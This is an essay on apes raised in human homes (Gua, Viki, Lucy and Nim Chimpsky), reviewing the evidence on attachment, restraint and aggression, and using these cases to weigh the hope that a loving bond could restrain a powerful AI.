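# Apes and Big Cats Raised as Family, and What They Suggest About Bonding With AI

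## Cross-fostering and the question it raises about AI

Cross-fostering means rearing a young animal with parents of another species. During the twentieth century, some psychologists, animal trainers and private owners raised infant chimpanzees, lions and tigers by hand in human homes, sometimes as if they were children. Many of these animals grew devoted to the people who raised them, but some later maimed or killed people.

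The cases have drawn new interest because of a question about artificial intelligence: if people raise a powerful non-human mind with love, will the bond restrain it? Those who take a relational approach to AI hope that good behaviour can come from upbringing, care and a two-way relationship as well as constraint. Critics point to chimpanzees and tigers, which can love the people who raised or looked after them and still do terrible harm once grown.

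### Four terms

In the cases that follow, the foster parents are human. A farmer who bottle-feeds an orphaned lamb in the kitchen is cross-fostering on a small scale. Attachment is a lasting bond in which an animal seeks out a particular individual for comfort and safety. A toddler who hears a dog bark and runs past several friendly adults to reach his mother is showing attachment.

Taming is different from domestication, though people often use the words interchangeably. Taming gets one animal used to people during its lifetime and doesn't change what its offspring inherit. A park squirrel that takes peanuts from someone's hand is tame to that extent, but its young will start out as wary as any others. Domestication is inherited change in a population that people have bred over generations to live with them. The dog is the familiar example, and experimenters have also bred foxes for tameness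 to watch the change happen. Someone who raises a chimpanzee in a house, dresses it and feeds it at the table has cross-fostered it, has probably won its attachment and has more or less tamed it. They haven't domesticated it, because it inherits what any other chimpanzee does.

### Gua, 1931–32

In 1909 the psychologist Lightner Witmer tested Peter, a stage chimpanzee who could open locks, hammer nails and force out a hoarse "mama". Witmer predicted that researchers would soon raise infant chimpanzees much as people raise children. Nadezhda Kohts did something close to this in Russia from 1913 to 1916 with a young male, Joni, and later compared him with her own son. According to the chapter on talking with chimpanzees in *How Animals Communicate*, Joni made at least 25 different sounds, all of them natural to chimpanzees, and Kohts concluded that he was "by no means human".

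Winthrop Kellogg, an American psychologist, wanted a stricter trial, an idea he had in 1927 as a graduate student. Benjamin and Bruce (1982), in *From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin*, guess that it came from an article published that year on the "wolf children" of India, two girls who had reportedly lived in a wolves' den. Kellogg thought such children had learned to be wild at an age when learning has its deepest effects, while the usual view was that they were feeble-minded from birth. Testing his view directly would have meant abandoning a baby in the jungle, so he and his wife Luella put an animal in a human home instead. Kellogg and Kellogg (1933) reasoned in *The Ape and the Child* that if an ape and a child grew up in the same home with the same treatment, the differences between them would point to heredity, and the human habits they came to share would show how much the environment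 could bring out.

Gua, a female chimpanzee, came from Yale University's ape station at Orange Park, Florida. She was seven and a half months old when she was taken from her mother by force on 26 June 1931. The Kelloggs' son Donald was then almost ten months old. The two infants lived together for nine months, until 28 March 1932, when Gua was about sixteen and a half months old and Donald almost nineteen.

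The Kelloggs dressed Gua, bathed her, wheeled her in a pram and sat her in a high chair. They ruled out cages, chains, food on the floor and scratching behind the ears, and they mostly let her pick up habits as a child does, without drilling. By Benjamin and Bruce's account, the couple worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week, testing everything from blood pressure and memory to reactions to tickling. They also tapped Gua's skull and their son's with a spoon to compare the sound.

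At first, Gua was often ahead of Donald. She was stronger, climbed better and walked upright sooner. At thirteen months she could eat with a spoon without much spilling, which Kellogg and Kellogg rated as the level of a child of eighteen months to two years. At fourteen months she opened doors by turning the knob. She also gave better warning when she needed the toilet and obeyed spoken commands more promptly.

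Each month both infants took the Gesell tests, a standard series for young children with tasks such as stacking blocks and fitting shapes into a board. In the first round Gua beat Donald on four items and Donald beat Gua on three. By the ninth the running count was 23 to 15 in Donald's favour. The Kelloggs warned against concluding that Gua had two-thirds of a child's intelligence, with good reason, since Donald passed 46 new items from the second round to the ninth and Gua passed 42. Some of her failures also had little to do with ability. She had to be coaxed into uncovering a cube under a cup, but she was quicker than Donald when the prize was a piece of apple.

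One infant overtook the other most clearly in understanding speech. The Kelloggs counted the spoken words and phrases to which each infant gave a distinct response.

| Months into the study | Gua | Donald |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 21 | 20 |
| 6 | 28 | 32 |
| 9 | 58 | 68 |

Gua never learned to speak. She arrived with a bark, a softer bark for food, a scream and an "oo-oo" cry. She put the food bark to new uses, as a kind of "yes", but she never babbled or added a sound. Every day for several months one of the Kelloggs laid her face up on his lap, said "papa" slowly and moved her lips in time with the word, but this produced only a few twitches. At fourteen months Donald began to copy Gua's food bark, and he was soon running up with an orange in his hand and grunting for it. He had three words at eleven and a half months and still only three when the experiment ended,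 because he lost old ones as he gained new ones.

The Kelloggs' observations of Gua's affections bear more directly on whether a bond restrains behaviour. For the first few days she clung to anyone who would pick her up. Then she settled on Winthrop, her main carer, and for a month she would hardly let go of his trouser leg. When he went out, she dragged his old coveralls around with her until he came back. If her carers ran off faster than she could follow, she screamed until her throat closed and she fell to the ground. After a scolding she would push forward for a kiss, and when she got it she sighed loudly enough to be heard a metre away.

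Gua's devotion to Winthrop could also make her aggressive. Kellogg and Kellogg report that in her sixteenth month, if Winthrop made a threatening movement towards Luella, Gua joined in against her, even using her teeth. She also attacked Luella if Luella threatened Winthrop. Gua was attached to Luella too, but that didn't protect Luella when Gua's stronger loyalty to Winthrop was involved. When Winthrop once went away for a week, Gua was clinging to Luella within days as hard as she had clung to him, and she switched back when he returned.

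Gua obeyed promptly but superficially. When told to stop gnawing the wall, she stopped at once but might start again a moment later. At eleven months she carried a forbidden block behind a piece of furniture and stooped to see whether anyone was watching before she chewed it. Donald did this sort of thing too, though less often, so her being an ape doesn't fully explain it. The Kelloggs had the impression that the forbidden act itself meant little to her and that she was trying to stay on good terms with the people in charge.

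The reason the study stopped after nine months is uncertain. The Kelloggs gave none in the book, and Winthrop gave none in the two articles he wrote on the subject in the 1960s. *Science: Babe & Ape* (1933), Time's review of the book, says they discontinued the experiment because they had made their point. Benjamin and Bruce speculate that the couple may have been exhausted or wanted the rest of their leave for writing. The couple may also have been alarmed by Donald's slow progress in speech, or afraid that Gua, who was growing stronger and less predictable, would hurt him by accident.

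All of these could be true. The fear of injury would matter most here, but the evidence for it is thin. The book describes Gua as docile and easier to handle than the boy. By its figures, she weighed about 8.4 kilograms when the experiment ended, less than the boy's 10.5 and far less than a grown chimpanzee's 54 to 73.

### Viki

The Kelloggs regretted not having had Gua from birth and thought a longer study would have been better. Keith and Catherine Hayes, of the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology in Florida, took in a female chimpanzee, Viki, within days of her birth and kept her in their home for six years.

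The Hayeses also made a far more determined attempt to teach speech. Voice training began when Viki was five months old, according to the notes on the clip *Viki Says "Mama"* in Mississippi State University's archive of Keith Hayes's films. She needed five months of training before she would reliably make even the crudest sound on command. The Hayeses shaped her mouth and lips with their hands, rewarded anything close to the sound they wanted, and used their hands less as she improved. After several years she could say four words: "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up". According to *How Animals Communicate*, "cup" and "up" came more easily because they resemble noises that chimpanzees already make.

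It is debatable how far these sounds, the result of years of patient teaching, count as words. *How Animals Communicate* describes them as hoarse, often inaudible and often attached to the wrong object. According to the archive's notes on another clip, *VS-10*, Viki eventually used "mama", "papa" and "cup" for the right people and things. In *Viki’s First Words*, Ekström (2023) analysed the sounds in a 1959 television film, where he could find three utterances of "papa" and one of "cup". They contained voiceless consonants but no vowels. "Papa" was a pair of clicks made with the lips, but the clicks had the same acoustic profile each time, which suggests that Viki had learned a fixed sequence of movements that was new to her. Four utterances are a small sample, and Ekström could not find "mama" or "up" in the film, though the archive does have footage of "mama".

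Growing up in a human home did not make Viki talkative either. Even at the age when children babble, she hardly made a sound. Mississippi State University's *Language and Communication* attributes the failure to speak to anatomy, since a chimpanzee's vocal system can barely produce the sounds of human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner, who later taught signs to a chimpanzee named Washoe, thought behaviour was an obstacle too. They counted chimpanzees' calls among the animal behaviours that resist training almost completely. A chimpanzee's hand movements are much easier to train, so later researchers turned from speech to sign language.

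In other respects Viki seems to have been much like a child. The Mississippi State archive includes its writer's recollection of Keith Hayes saying that language was the only difference he and his colleagues could find between her and normal children. This is one man's memory of a conversation, and it concerns a young animal, so it is weak evidence. Viki's dependence on her carers is visible in the film *VS-3*, where she begins to shriek when Keith Hayes moves a short way off.

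### Three separate claims

Arguments from animals like Gua and Viki, whether hopeful or gloomy, tend to run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

One is that the animal forms a real bond, and for infants the evidence is strong. Gua's easy switch to Luella gives some support to the sceptical view that an infant clings to whoever keeps it safe, but she went back to Winthrop when he returned, and his empty coveralls could neither feed nor defend her. Evidence from infants cannot show whether the attachment lasts once the animal no longer needs looking after.

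A much stronger claim is that the bond restrains the animal when it is frightened, aroused or thwarted. Even years of gentleness in an animal that is calm, fed and getting its own way are no evidence for this. Gua's record is mixed. When frightened, she usually ran into her carers' arms, but Kellogg and Kellogg note that she would bite if something strange had her cornered, and she attacked Luella during quarrels. She weighed only eight kilograms, which limited the damage she could do.

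The remaining claim is that upbringing changes the dispositions the animal had at birth. The Kelloggs tried to settle this for Gua by asking of each of her behaviours whether she could have developed it without a human home. Skills like using a spoon and opening doors plainly needed one, and they thought kissing for forgiveness did too. They also listed the ways she differed from a child and fell short of human standards, including her constant biting and chewing, her brief attention and many of her emotional reactions. They found none that clearly depended on her human surroundings. They left a few behaviours as doubtful, including her fierce attachment to one person. The sorting was their own judgement about a single animal, and they expected readers to disagree with parts of it. Still, it is consistent with the idea that a human home teaches a chimpanzee skills and manners but leaves its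 temperament much as it was.

The relational hope for AI depends on restraint, which could come from a bond strong enough to hold a dangerous disposition in check or from an upbringing that leaves no such disposition. Neither experiment provides much evidence for either possibility, because both ended in childhood. Kellogg and Kellogg put a chimpanzee's puberty at about the same age as a human's, and Viki's six years in the house fell well short of that. Better evidence has to come from animals whose carers kept them until the animals were strong enough to be dangerous.

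## Lucy, the chimpanzee raised as a daughter

Lucy lived in Oklahoma as the daughter of Maurice and Jane Temerlin until 1977, when she was about twelve. The journalist Charles Siebert explains in Radiolab's *Lucy, the epilogue* (2010) that most people who raise a chimpanzee as a substitute child part with it sooner, once it grows too strong and wilful. The Temerlins kept Lucy into sexual maturity, so her case covers years that are missing for Gua and Viki.

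### Childhood in Oklahoma

Lucy was born in 1964 on a Florida chimpanzee farm owned by two carnival performers. When Lucy was two days old, Jane Temerlin sedated Lucy's mother with a Coca-Cola laced with phencyclidine and flew home with the baby on a commercial airline. Jane's husband, Maurice, described this in his memoir, *Lucy: Growing Up Human* (1975), which a narrator reads from in Radiolab's *Lucy* (2010). Maurice was a psychotherapist who chaired the University of Oklahoma's psychology department. He wanted to know how human a chimpanzee could become with the right upbringing, including whether she would learn to love her foster parents.

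His colleague William Lemmon ran the research programme, which placed infant chimpanzees in human homes. *Bringing Up Mae and Lucy*, a university magazine's report from Lucy's first months, describes the plan. Lemmon would reward Lucy with food for making sounds and gradually move on to words, while her half-sister Mae, in another household, would get no speech training, as a comparison. Neither would see another chimpanzee until she matured. Lemmon would then try to breed them and watch how they treated their young.

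He already had some idea of what might go wrong. His daughter had hand-reared an orphaned lamb that later took no interest in its own newborn. He had also tried to introduce a hand-raised female macaque to a group of wild-raised macaques. She outweighed half of them but ended up at the bottom of the group because she didn't understand their signals.

Hess reports in *Nim Chimpsky* that Lemmon controlled the chimpanzees at his own institute with an electric cattle prod. When a friend asked how he disciplined a chimpanzee, he answered, "Any way you can."

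The Temerlins' methods were gentler. By about age one, Lucy was eating at the table with cutlery and had begun to dress herself in skirts. She would pull Maurice to his feet to make him chase her, then look back to check that he was close behind. From about 1970, the psychologist Roger Fouts, who had worked with Washoe, came for a few hours a day to teach her signs. When he or his student Sue Savage-Rumbaugh arrived, Lucy would put the kettle on, make tea, and leaf through magazines with her guest.

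Siebert puts Lucy's vocabulary at about 250 signs, while The Daily Beast's *The Tragedy—and Urgent Warning—Behind Lucy, the Chimp Raised to Be Human*, a review of a 2021 documentary, gives about 120. Fouts, her teacher, recalls that she called watermelon "candy drink" and an old radish "cry hurt food". He also says that she once blamed Savage-Rumbaugh for a mess on the floor, then admitted making it and signed "sorry". These are anecdotes, and she might have signed "candy" and "drink" as separate remarks about something sweet and wet. Still, they suggest that she paid close attention to the people around her.

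The memoir's account of Lucy's affection is more relevant. Gua had run to her carers for comfort, but Lucy also comforted hers. When Jane was upset, Lucy put an arm around her, groomed her or kissed her. When Jane was ill, Lucy brought her food and shared her own.

### Bars inside the house

As Lucy matured, the household became harder to run. Maurice wrote that she could turn a tidy living room into chaos in under five minutes. She jumped and bounced on guests, and friends and relatives came less often. He estimated that she was five to seven times as strong as he was and could literally tear the couple apart. Siebert says that by the time she was ten, they had fitted part of the house with bars and padded rooms for her.

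None of the main accounts of Lucy's life records a severe attack on anyone. The passages of the memoir that Radiolab broadcast describe damage to rooms and fear of what she might do, but no injury. Only Entertainment Daily, a website that covers television, says that she bit someone and threatened others after reaching sexual maturity, and it doesn't say who was bitten, when it happened or how bad the wound was.

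In 1976 the Temerlins hired Janis Carter, a 25-year-old graduate student, to feed Lucy and clean up after her. The Daily Beast reports that they forbade Carter to touch Lucy because Carter might well lose a finger or two. Lucy had been difficult with earlier caretakers and was openly aggressive towards Carter at first. She gradually softened, and one day she showed that she wanted to groom Carter. Carter hesitated but let her, and soon groomed Lucy in return. Carter thought she succeeded because she arrived when Lucy was looking for a friend besides her parents.

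Lucy didn't find that company among chimpanzees. Savage-Rumbaugh was present when Lucy first met an adult male chimpanzee. He sat and held out his hand, but Lucy was frightened and tried to get away. According to the memoir, her sexual interest was already directed at men. Afterward, Savage-Rumbaugh thought that Lucy was stranded between humans and other animals, in a category that had no name.

### From the Temerlins' house to an island

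The Temerlins spent a year visiting zoos, laboratories and retirement homes for chimpanzees. They thought every place was too much like a cage for an animal they regarded as their daughter, so they decided to release her in Africa. In September 1977 they flew with Lucy and Carter to Dakar, in Senegal, and drove on to a nature reserve in Gambia. Lucy travelled in the cargo hold, and the first-class passengers could hear her scream.

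Lucy spent her first night there in an outdoor enclosure. The Temerlins left after a few weeks. Carter had planned to stay about three weeks but found she couldn't leave, because Lucy was losing weight and hair, had skin infections, refused her new diet and kept away from the other chimpanzees. After more than a year, Carter moved Lucy and other formerly captive chimpanzees to an uninhabited island in the Gambia River.

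Carter expected the chimpanzees to enjoy their freedom, but they clung to her. She walked them round the island pointing out fruit and leaves, but they showed more interest in her cooking pots and toothbrush. She persuaded some British army officers to build a metal cage and fly it in by helicopter, and she lived in it to keep the chimpanzees away from her belongings. They slept on top, and when a hyena called in the night, they squealed and defecated on her.

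After about a year most of the chimpanzees lost interest and went off to forage, but Lucy stayed by the cage. Carter signed for her to go, and Lucy signed back that Carter should come. If Carter ignored her and then looked up, Lucy signed "hurt". Lucy grew thinner. Carter ate ants and the sticky latex of figs in front of her to set an example, but Lucy turned her head away. Carter threw her enough food to keep her alive and began to think Lucy would rather starve than work for a meal.

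This went on for years. One evening the two fell asleep on the ground after a long walk, and when Carter woke, Lucy was holding her hand and offering her a leaf. Carter offered it back and Lucy ate it. After that, Carter says, Lucy began to find food for herself.

Accounts conflict on how far Lucy recovered. HBO Max's *Lucy The Human Chimp Synopsis* (2021), written to promote the documentary, calls her the only chimpanzee humanised from birth to have lived successfully in the wild. Stella Brewer, who had founded the Gambian project with her father, disagreed in a letter printed in Animal People's *Did poachers really kill Lucy, the sign language chimp?* (2006). By Brewer's account, Lucy stayed underweight and never bore young, though chimpanzees usually first give birth at about thirteen. Brewer had meant her to retire to an island with a few other chimpanzees, where people would keep giving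 her food, magazines and toys. She blamed Carter for putting Lucy through years of confusing training, and herself for not stepping in. Project workers also put out food and checked on the animals on the island where Lucy lived. "Successfully in the wild" is therefore too strong, though Lucy did live there for years and learned to forage to some extent.

### Dash's attack

The worst attack in Lucy's story came from another chimpanzee, Dash, a young male whom Carter had raised for most of his life and taught to gather food and recognise crocodiles. In 1985, when he was sexually mature and the oldest male in the group, he charged her and dragged her a long way through the forest. Smithsonian magazine's *35 Who Made a Difference* reports that she got caught in a thorn bush, rolled into the water and swam back to her cage. While nursing her wounds, she realised that she no longer led the group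 and would have to leave the island.

Carter saw the attack as a bid for rank, and observations of wild chimpanzees make that plausible. Barbara Smuts, who studied them in Tanzania, told Radiolab that a maturing male intimidates the females one at a time, until each gives way, before he challenges any adult male. A young male named Goblin was doing this when he began to punch and shove Smuts too. He once jumped on her back and rolled down a hill with her. He stopped only after she punched him in the face in a fight over a raincoat.

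If Carter was right about Dash, years of care did not exempt her from a rising male's challenge. They may even have made her a target, because she lived with the chimpanzees and led them, and a rising male would want that position. This is a conjecture from one attack, known mainly from Carter's own account, and nobody can say what Dash felt about her. She remained fond of him. When Dash was thirty and down to his last tooth, the magazine described her as talking about him like the mother of an ageing son.

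### The embrace and the dispute over Lucy's death

For about a year after she moved off the island, Carter only circled it by boat. Then she landed, bringing Lucy's mirror, some books and drawing materials. Lucy looked at them and signed to herself in the mirror. Suddenly she threw an arm around Carter and, panting softly, held her so tightly that Carter could hardly breathe. Carter took the panting to mean that everything was all right now. Someone in the boat photographed the embrace. When the other chimpanzees moved off, Lucy got up and followed them without looking back.

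Lucy was still alive in mid-September 1987. Carter told Radiolab that a later search found a skeleton close to where her cage had stood. She recognised Lucy by the gap in the front teeth and the length of the body, and no other chimpanzee was missing. The skull, hands and feet lay apart from the rest, and there was no trace of skin or hair. Carter inferred that a person had killed Lucy. She imagines that a fisherman or some other local person arrived at the island, that Lucy walked over with her usual confidence in people, and that the startled visitor shot her. Carter says she developed this scenario to cope with the death. Siebert reports another conjecture, that poachers killed Lucy and took her hands.

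Brewer rejected both versions in her letter. She wrote that Bruno Bubane, a member of her staff, had found bones some weeks after Lucy disappeared. They were widely scattered and partly under fallen leaves, with grass growing through them. A carcass rots fast in the humid end of the rainy season, and the island's wild pigs and hyenas could have pulled it apart. Skin and small bones would have vanished in any case, so their absence was not evidence of a poacher. She thought illness, a fall, snakebite or even lightning was more likely.

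In a note under the letter, the editor of Animal People gave the opposing case from the books of Dale Peterson, who had interviewed both women. Peterson described a skeleton missing only its hands and feet, with no sign of a fall or an attack by other animals. On this account, snakebite or a sudden virus was unlikely because Lucy would have been strong enough to reach the place where workers left food.

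The witnesses disagree even about whether the skeleton was whole. Brewer was writing nineteen years later and had an old quarrel with Carter over how to treat Lucy, but her main point doesn't depend on her memory. A body left in the open for weeks would lose its skin whether or not anyone had shot the animal. Peterson's reasoning assumes that a dying chimpanzee would head for the feeding place and live long enough to get there. None of these accounts mentions a bullet or a specialist's examination of the bones. Brewer prefers illness or a fall as the explanation but has no direct evidence for either, so the cause of death is unknown. This uncertainty matters because writers often tell the poaching story as fact and draw the moral that the trust in people Lucy learned as a child killed her, which is possible but unproven.

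### Bond, restraint and upbringing

Lucy's life supports the claim about the bond more than it supports the other two. She comforted Jane as well as seeking comfort. She formed a new attachment to Carter when she was nearly grown, which infant clinging can't easily explain, and it lasted through a year apart. By the time of the embrace, she had other chimpanzees for company and no longer depended on Carter for food. The meaning given to the panting is Carter's interpretation, but Lucy plainly sought her out.

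It is harder to judge whether the bond restrained her. Lucy lived with the Temerlins for about twelve years and at close quarters with Carter for several more, and none of the three reports a serious injury from her, which is better than her strength would lead one to expect. In the later Oklahoma years, though, the bars and the rule against touching her must be part of the reason. She was also rough with guests and most caretakers, who had no such bond with her. At most, then, affection may have protected the few people she was attached to, and even they did not trust it enough to go on living with her. A similar bond did not stop Dash, who lived on the same island, from attacking the person who had raised him.

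Lucy's upbringing changed her more deeply than the Kelloggs' experience with Gua would suggest. She learned table manners and signs, and her upbringing also seems to have shaped whom she was attracted to and which species she thought she belonged to. These changes left her afraid of the first male chimpanzee she met and unwilling to look for food in a forest, and she was still unmanageable in a house as an adult.

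Radiolab's *Lucy* (2024), a repeat broadcast with added material, describes a different arrangement that Savage-Rumbaugh later tried with a bonobo named Kanzi. She raised him with as much love as she gave her son, but he still had his bonobo mother, who could teach him what she knew of bonobo life. Visitors still met the grown Kanzi through a wire fence. Siebert concluded from Lucy's life that people should instead fence themselves off from wild apes and leave them alone.

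Lucy suffered more from the experiment than the Temerlins did. They lost their furniture, many of their visitors and eventually Lucy herself. Lucy was two days old when she lost her mother, and she grew up without other chimpanzees. She spent her last years in Oklahoma largely in a cage, then went hungry in a place she had not chosen. In an old television interview, Maurice conceded that she might have missed something by not knowing chimpanzees. Jane says in the documentary that she wouldn't take a chimpanzee from its mother again.

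## Nim Chimpsky, raised in a family for a language experiment

Lucy's foster parents wanted to know how human a chimpanzee could become. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, asked the narrower question of whether a chimpanzee could make a sentence. In December 1973 he brought a two-week-old male from William Lemmon's institute in Oklahoma to live with a family in Manhattan.

Terrace named the infant Nim Chimpsky after the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that only humans have the capacity for grammar. Terrace expected Nim to prove Chomsky wrong. He had trained under the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who thought people learn language much as they learn other behaviour.

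Other researchers had already taught apes to use signs as words. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) examined whether an ape could also make sentences, which requires knowing rules for combining a limited vocabulary into any number of new meanings. A single example can't show that an ape knows such rules. When Roger Fouts asked Washoe "what that?" in front of a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have named the water and then the bird. Telling which would require knowing whether she regularly put describing signs first, but her teachers, the Gardners, had mostly not reported the order of her signs. Terrace's team planned to record the order of Nim's signs.

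### A family, then sixty teachers

Nim's foster mother was Stephanie LaFarge, a former student of Terrace's with a large household of children and stepchildren. She carried him on her body for almost two years, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *The Chimp That Learned Sign Language*. His biographer, Elizabeth Hess, told Salon in *The chimp who thought he was a boy* that he wore toddler's clothes, ate at the table with utensils and bounced on the family's waterbed. When LaFarge cried, he brought her tissues, and after a scolding he demanded a hug.

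Nobody in the house was fluent in signing, which was an obvious problem for teaching Nim language. The science writer Edmund Blair Bolles complains about this in Scientific American's *"Project Nim" Reveals a Scientific Scandal*. Nim also broke things, and LaFarge's husband was never comfortable with him. In August 1975 Terrace moved him to Delafield, a mansion in the Bronx that belonged to Columbia. Most accounts say Nim spent 18 months with the family. Terrace and colleagues say he stayed 21 months, but LaFarge was the central person in his life only for the first 18.

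Four or five trainers lived with him at Delafield, and several times a week someone drove him to lessons in a classroom at Columbia. His main carer was now Laura-Ann Petitto, a young psychology student. In *Impish chimp changed science*, Petitto (2000) remembers him hiding her cooking pots and gagging with laughter on top of the refrigerator while she searched. During thunderstorms she would wake to find him sitting on her chest.

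Nim was 34 months old when Petitto left, and he then became attached to two other resident teachers, one of them Joyce Butler. In less than four years in New York, he also had 60 temporary volunteer teachers. He reacted more strongly to staff changes as he grew older. According to the 1979 Kirkus review of Terrace's book *Nim*, Terrace thought the departure of three live-in teachers permanently harmed Nim's development.

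Nim is therefore a poor test of what steady affection can do. Lucy had the same two parents for about twelve years, while Nim lost his main carer twice before he was three. He may have hurt people because of his nature, these losses or both.

### What the records seemed to show

Nim's teachers shaped his hands into signs and prompted him less as he learned. During lessons they whispered into a cassette recorder, noting what he signed and whether he had needed help. The team counted a sign as learned once three observers had independently seen him use it unprompted and he had done so on five days in a row. By September 1977 he had learned 125 signs.

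In *Project Nim*, a 2011 article responding to a documentary of the same name, Terrace says that the teachers recorded more than 20,000 sequences of signs over 27 months. These records looked promising at first. For example, when Nim paired a verb with "me" or "Nim", he put the verb first 788 times, as in "tickle me", and second only 158 times.

The team considered whether Nim just preferred to make some signs first and others last, whatever he was asking for. If so, they could have predicted how often he used each pairing from how often each kind of sign came first or second. These predictions had almost no correlation with the actual frequencies (0.0036), so he appeared to be following a rule.

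Over the last 19 months of the project, Nim's vocabulary grew from 42 signs to 125, but his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs. Children who start at that length go on to longer utterances and use the extra words to add information. When Nim added signs, he mostly repeated himself, so that "play me" became "play me Nim". His longest sequence, an attempt to get an orange, had sixteen signs but only five different ones.

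### A quarter of a second

About a year after the project ended, while preparing his results for publication, Terrace rewatched a videotape he had already seen at least a dozen times. This time he noticed that about a quarter of a second before Nim signed, the teacher had made the same sign or a similar one.

The team analysed three and a half hours of tape from nine sessions. Nim's utterances directly followed a teacher's 87 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for children at a similar stage. Of those utterances, 39 per cent merely repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. Such repetition made up 18 per cent of what the children said and fell to 2 per cent as their language developed. Nim also often began signing while his teacher was still signing, which young children learning to sign or speak seldom do with their parents.

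Terrace had even photographed the prompting without realising it. One series of his pictures shows Nim signing what looks like a short sentence, "me hug cat", to a teacher holding a cat. They also show the teacher signing "you" while Nim signs "me", and "who?" while he signs "cat".

Terrace concluded that Nim signed to get rewards he couldn't get otherwise and never just to start a conversation. He told Cantor (2019), in *Project Nim Revisited*, that the rewards included hugs as well as food and drink. The finding undermines the idea that Nim was telling people about his thoughts and feelings, but it doesn't show that he lacked attachments, since he wanted the hugs he signed for.

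### The reply from Washoe's teachers

Terrace later argued that other signing apes were imitating their teachers too, which put him at odds with Fouts and the Gardners. The philosopher and animal advocate Peter Singer took their side in an exchange with Terrace in the New York Review of Books, quoting Chris O'Sullivan, a researcher who had worked with Nim after the project. O'Sullivan argued that Terrace, unlike Fouts and the Gardners, had failed to see that children absorb language by living where people use it. When O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager tested Nim again in a conversational setting, he signed spontaneously far more often than in formal training.

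Singer also cited reports by Roger and Deborah Fouts that Washoe taught signs to her adopted son, Loulis, and that the chimpanzees in her group signed to one another when no people were present. If those reports are accurate, people didn't prompt all of the chimpanzees' signing.

Mark Seidenberg, a graduate student at Columbia during the project, is unimpressed by this evidence. In *Seidenberg on Singer and Nim*, he accuses Washoe's teachers of reading the most generous possible meaning into her signs and says that Fouts did no systematic research with her. Terrace and colleagues had also examined a film the Gardners made of Washoe. It showed 35 sequences of more than one sign, and each came after a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. A film is a small sample, but the Gardners presumably chose good examples.

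O'Sullivan and Yeager's test is harder for Terrace to dismiss, because they tested Nim himself. Their results suggest that Terrace's lessons produced some of the imitation he found, although his team saw no systematic difference between Nim's signing in the classroom and at Delafield. Terrace's case that apes don't form sentences is stronger than his claim that they sign only on demand, since signs can be spontaneous without forming sentences. In a second exchange with Singer, Terrace said he had yet to see scientific evidence that apes take turns in conversation to share information for its own sake.

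Even if the critics are right about Washoe, Terrace's mistake about Nim is instructive because he was an experienced experimenter and had the evidence on tape. He later said he had kept his eyes on Nim's hands because he thought they were making history. He also wanted the result. *Hanging from the Language Tree* (Rodriguez, 2009) quotes him admitting to a fantasy of being Doctor Dolittle.

Terrace and colleagues say that neither Nim's teachers nor the many expert signers who observed him had realised how much the teachers were leading him. Seidenberg remembers more doubt, and says that he and Petitto told Terrace how drastically Nim's behaviour differed from a child's. Both accounts can be true, since people can doubt that an ape is using language without noticing the teachers' prompts. Knowing Nim well was evidently not enough to reveal those prompts, and the same caution applies to people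 who judge an AI's affection by talking to it. The team found the error by recording both sides of the exchange and comparing Nim with children.

### Bites and apologies

Nim began biting before he was a year old, while he still lived with LaFarge, so the later losses can't fully explain his aggression. The most detailed reports of injuries come from reviews of *Project Nim*, James Marsh's documentary based on Hess's biography. Pullum (2011), in *Nim*, reports that Nim gave Petitto serious bite wounds, one of which needed 37 stitches. If this happened while she worked on the project, Nim was not yet three. Petitto doesn't mention the bites in her article, but she wrote it as a tribute just after his death.

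Nim also bit another woman in the face and nearly tore her cheek off. KQED describes her as a carer and places the attack after Petitto left, so it probably happened in the project's last year. Neither review names her. According to KQED, Nim frantically signed "I'm sorry" as she bled.

In *What Might Be Learned from Studying Language in the Chimpanzee?*, written while the project was under way, Terrace and Bever report that before Nim learned "sorry", he sometimes signed "hug" after doing something wrong, such as biting too hard. They thought he was asking for reassurance, which is a more modest interpretation than remorse. After he learned "sorry", "sorry hug" became one of his most common pairs, with 123 entries in the records. Like Gua with her kisses, he seems to have cared about getting back on good terms. That is some evidence of a bond, but his desire to make up came after the bite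 and hadn't prevented it.

Nim badly injured Petitto, although she was one of the people he was closest to. Their attachment didn't reliably protect her, even when he was a small fraction of his adult size. Her wounds don't show that attachment made him more dangerous, because she also spent more time within his reach than most people did.

Petitto first met Nim when she came for a job interview and someone pushed her into a room where he stood with his teeth bared and his hair on end. She turned her back and dropped to the floor, and he began to pick through her hair as chimpanzees do when they groom one another. She believes she had accidentally made a chimpanzee's gesture of submission, so affection wasn't what stopped him that time either.

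In 2011, Terrace wrote that Nim's disposition was "generally benign" but that his innate aggressiveness could show "at the slightest provocation", and that Nim had hurt several people as he matured. If Terrace was right, many peaceful days with Nim gave little assurance about how he would behave when upset.

### Why the project ended

In September 1977 Terrace flew Nim back to Oklahoma. He has given several reasons. In 1979 he and his colleagues wrote that they lacked the resources to hire enough qualified permanent teachers. The alternative was to keep Nim with "babysitters" who could look after him, but not all of them could advance his signing. In 2011 Terrace wrote that he had collected enough data, that Nim would benefit from the company of chimpanzees, and that Nim would probably have seriously injured a teacher if he had stayed. Terrace gave Nim's age at the time as almost five, but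 Nim was not yet four.

The reasons given for ending the project are compatible. More money would have paid for a stable staff, and without one Nim grew harder to manage. The claim about data is the least convincing reason to stop, because Terrace's 1979 book called for another five-year study with eight full-time teachers, at a cost of over a million dollars. The danger was real by 1977, but Terrace doesn't seem to have planned for it. He concedes in the Los Angeles Times' *Nonfiction Film* (2011) that he hadn't used common sense about what would happen as Nim grew stronger. Disappointment with Nim's signing can't have been the reason if, as Terrace says, he discovered the prompting a year after the project ended.

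### The laboratory and the ranch

Hess says Nim, who had known only people, was terrified when he was put in a cage with other chimpanzees. Bob Ingersoll, who worked at the Oklahoma institute and befriended Nim, thought he gradually learned to be a chimpanzee again in the company of his brothers. But the institute lost its funding in 1981, and within a year Lemmon had sold Nim to a medical laboratory at New York University.

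Ingersoll wrote press releases and organised protests, with little success until a lawyer took up the case, according to The Rumpus (2011). Terrace says he led the rescue himself by calling newspapers and talking to the university. The laboratory released Nim and one of his brothers but kept the other chimpanzees. Signing had made Nim famous, which gave him an advantage over the others.

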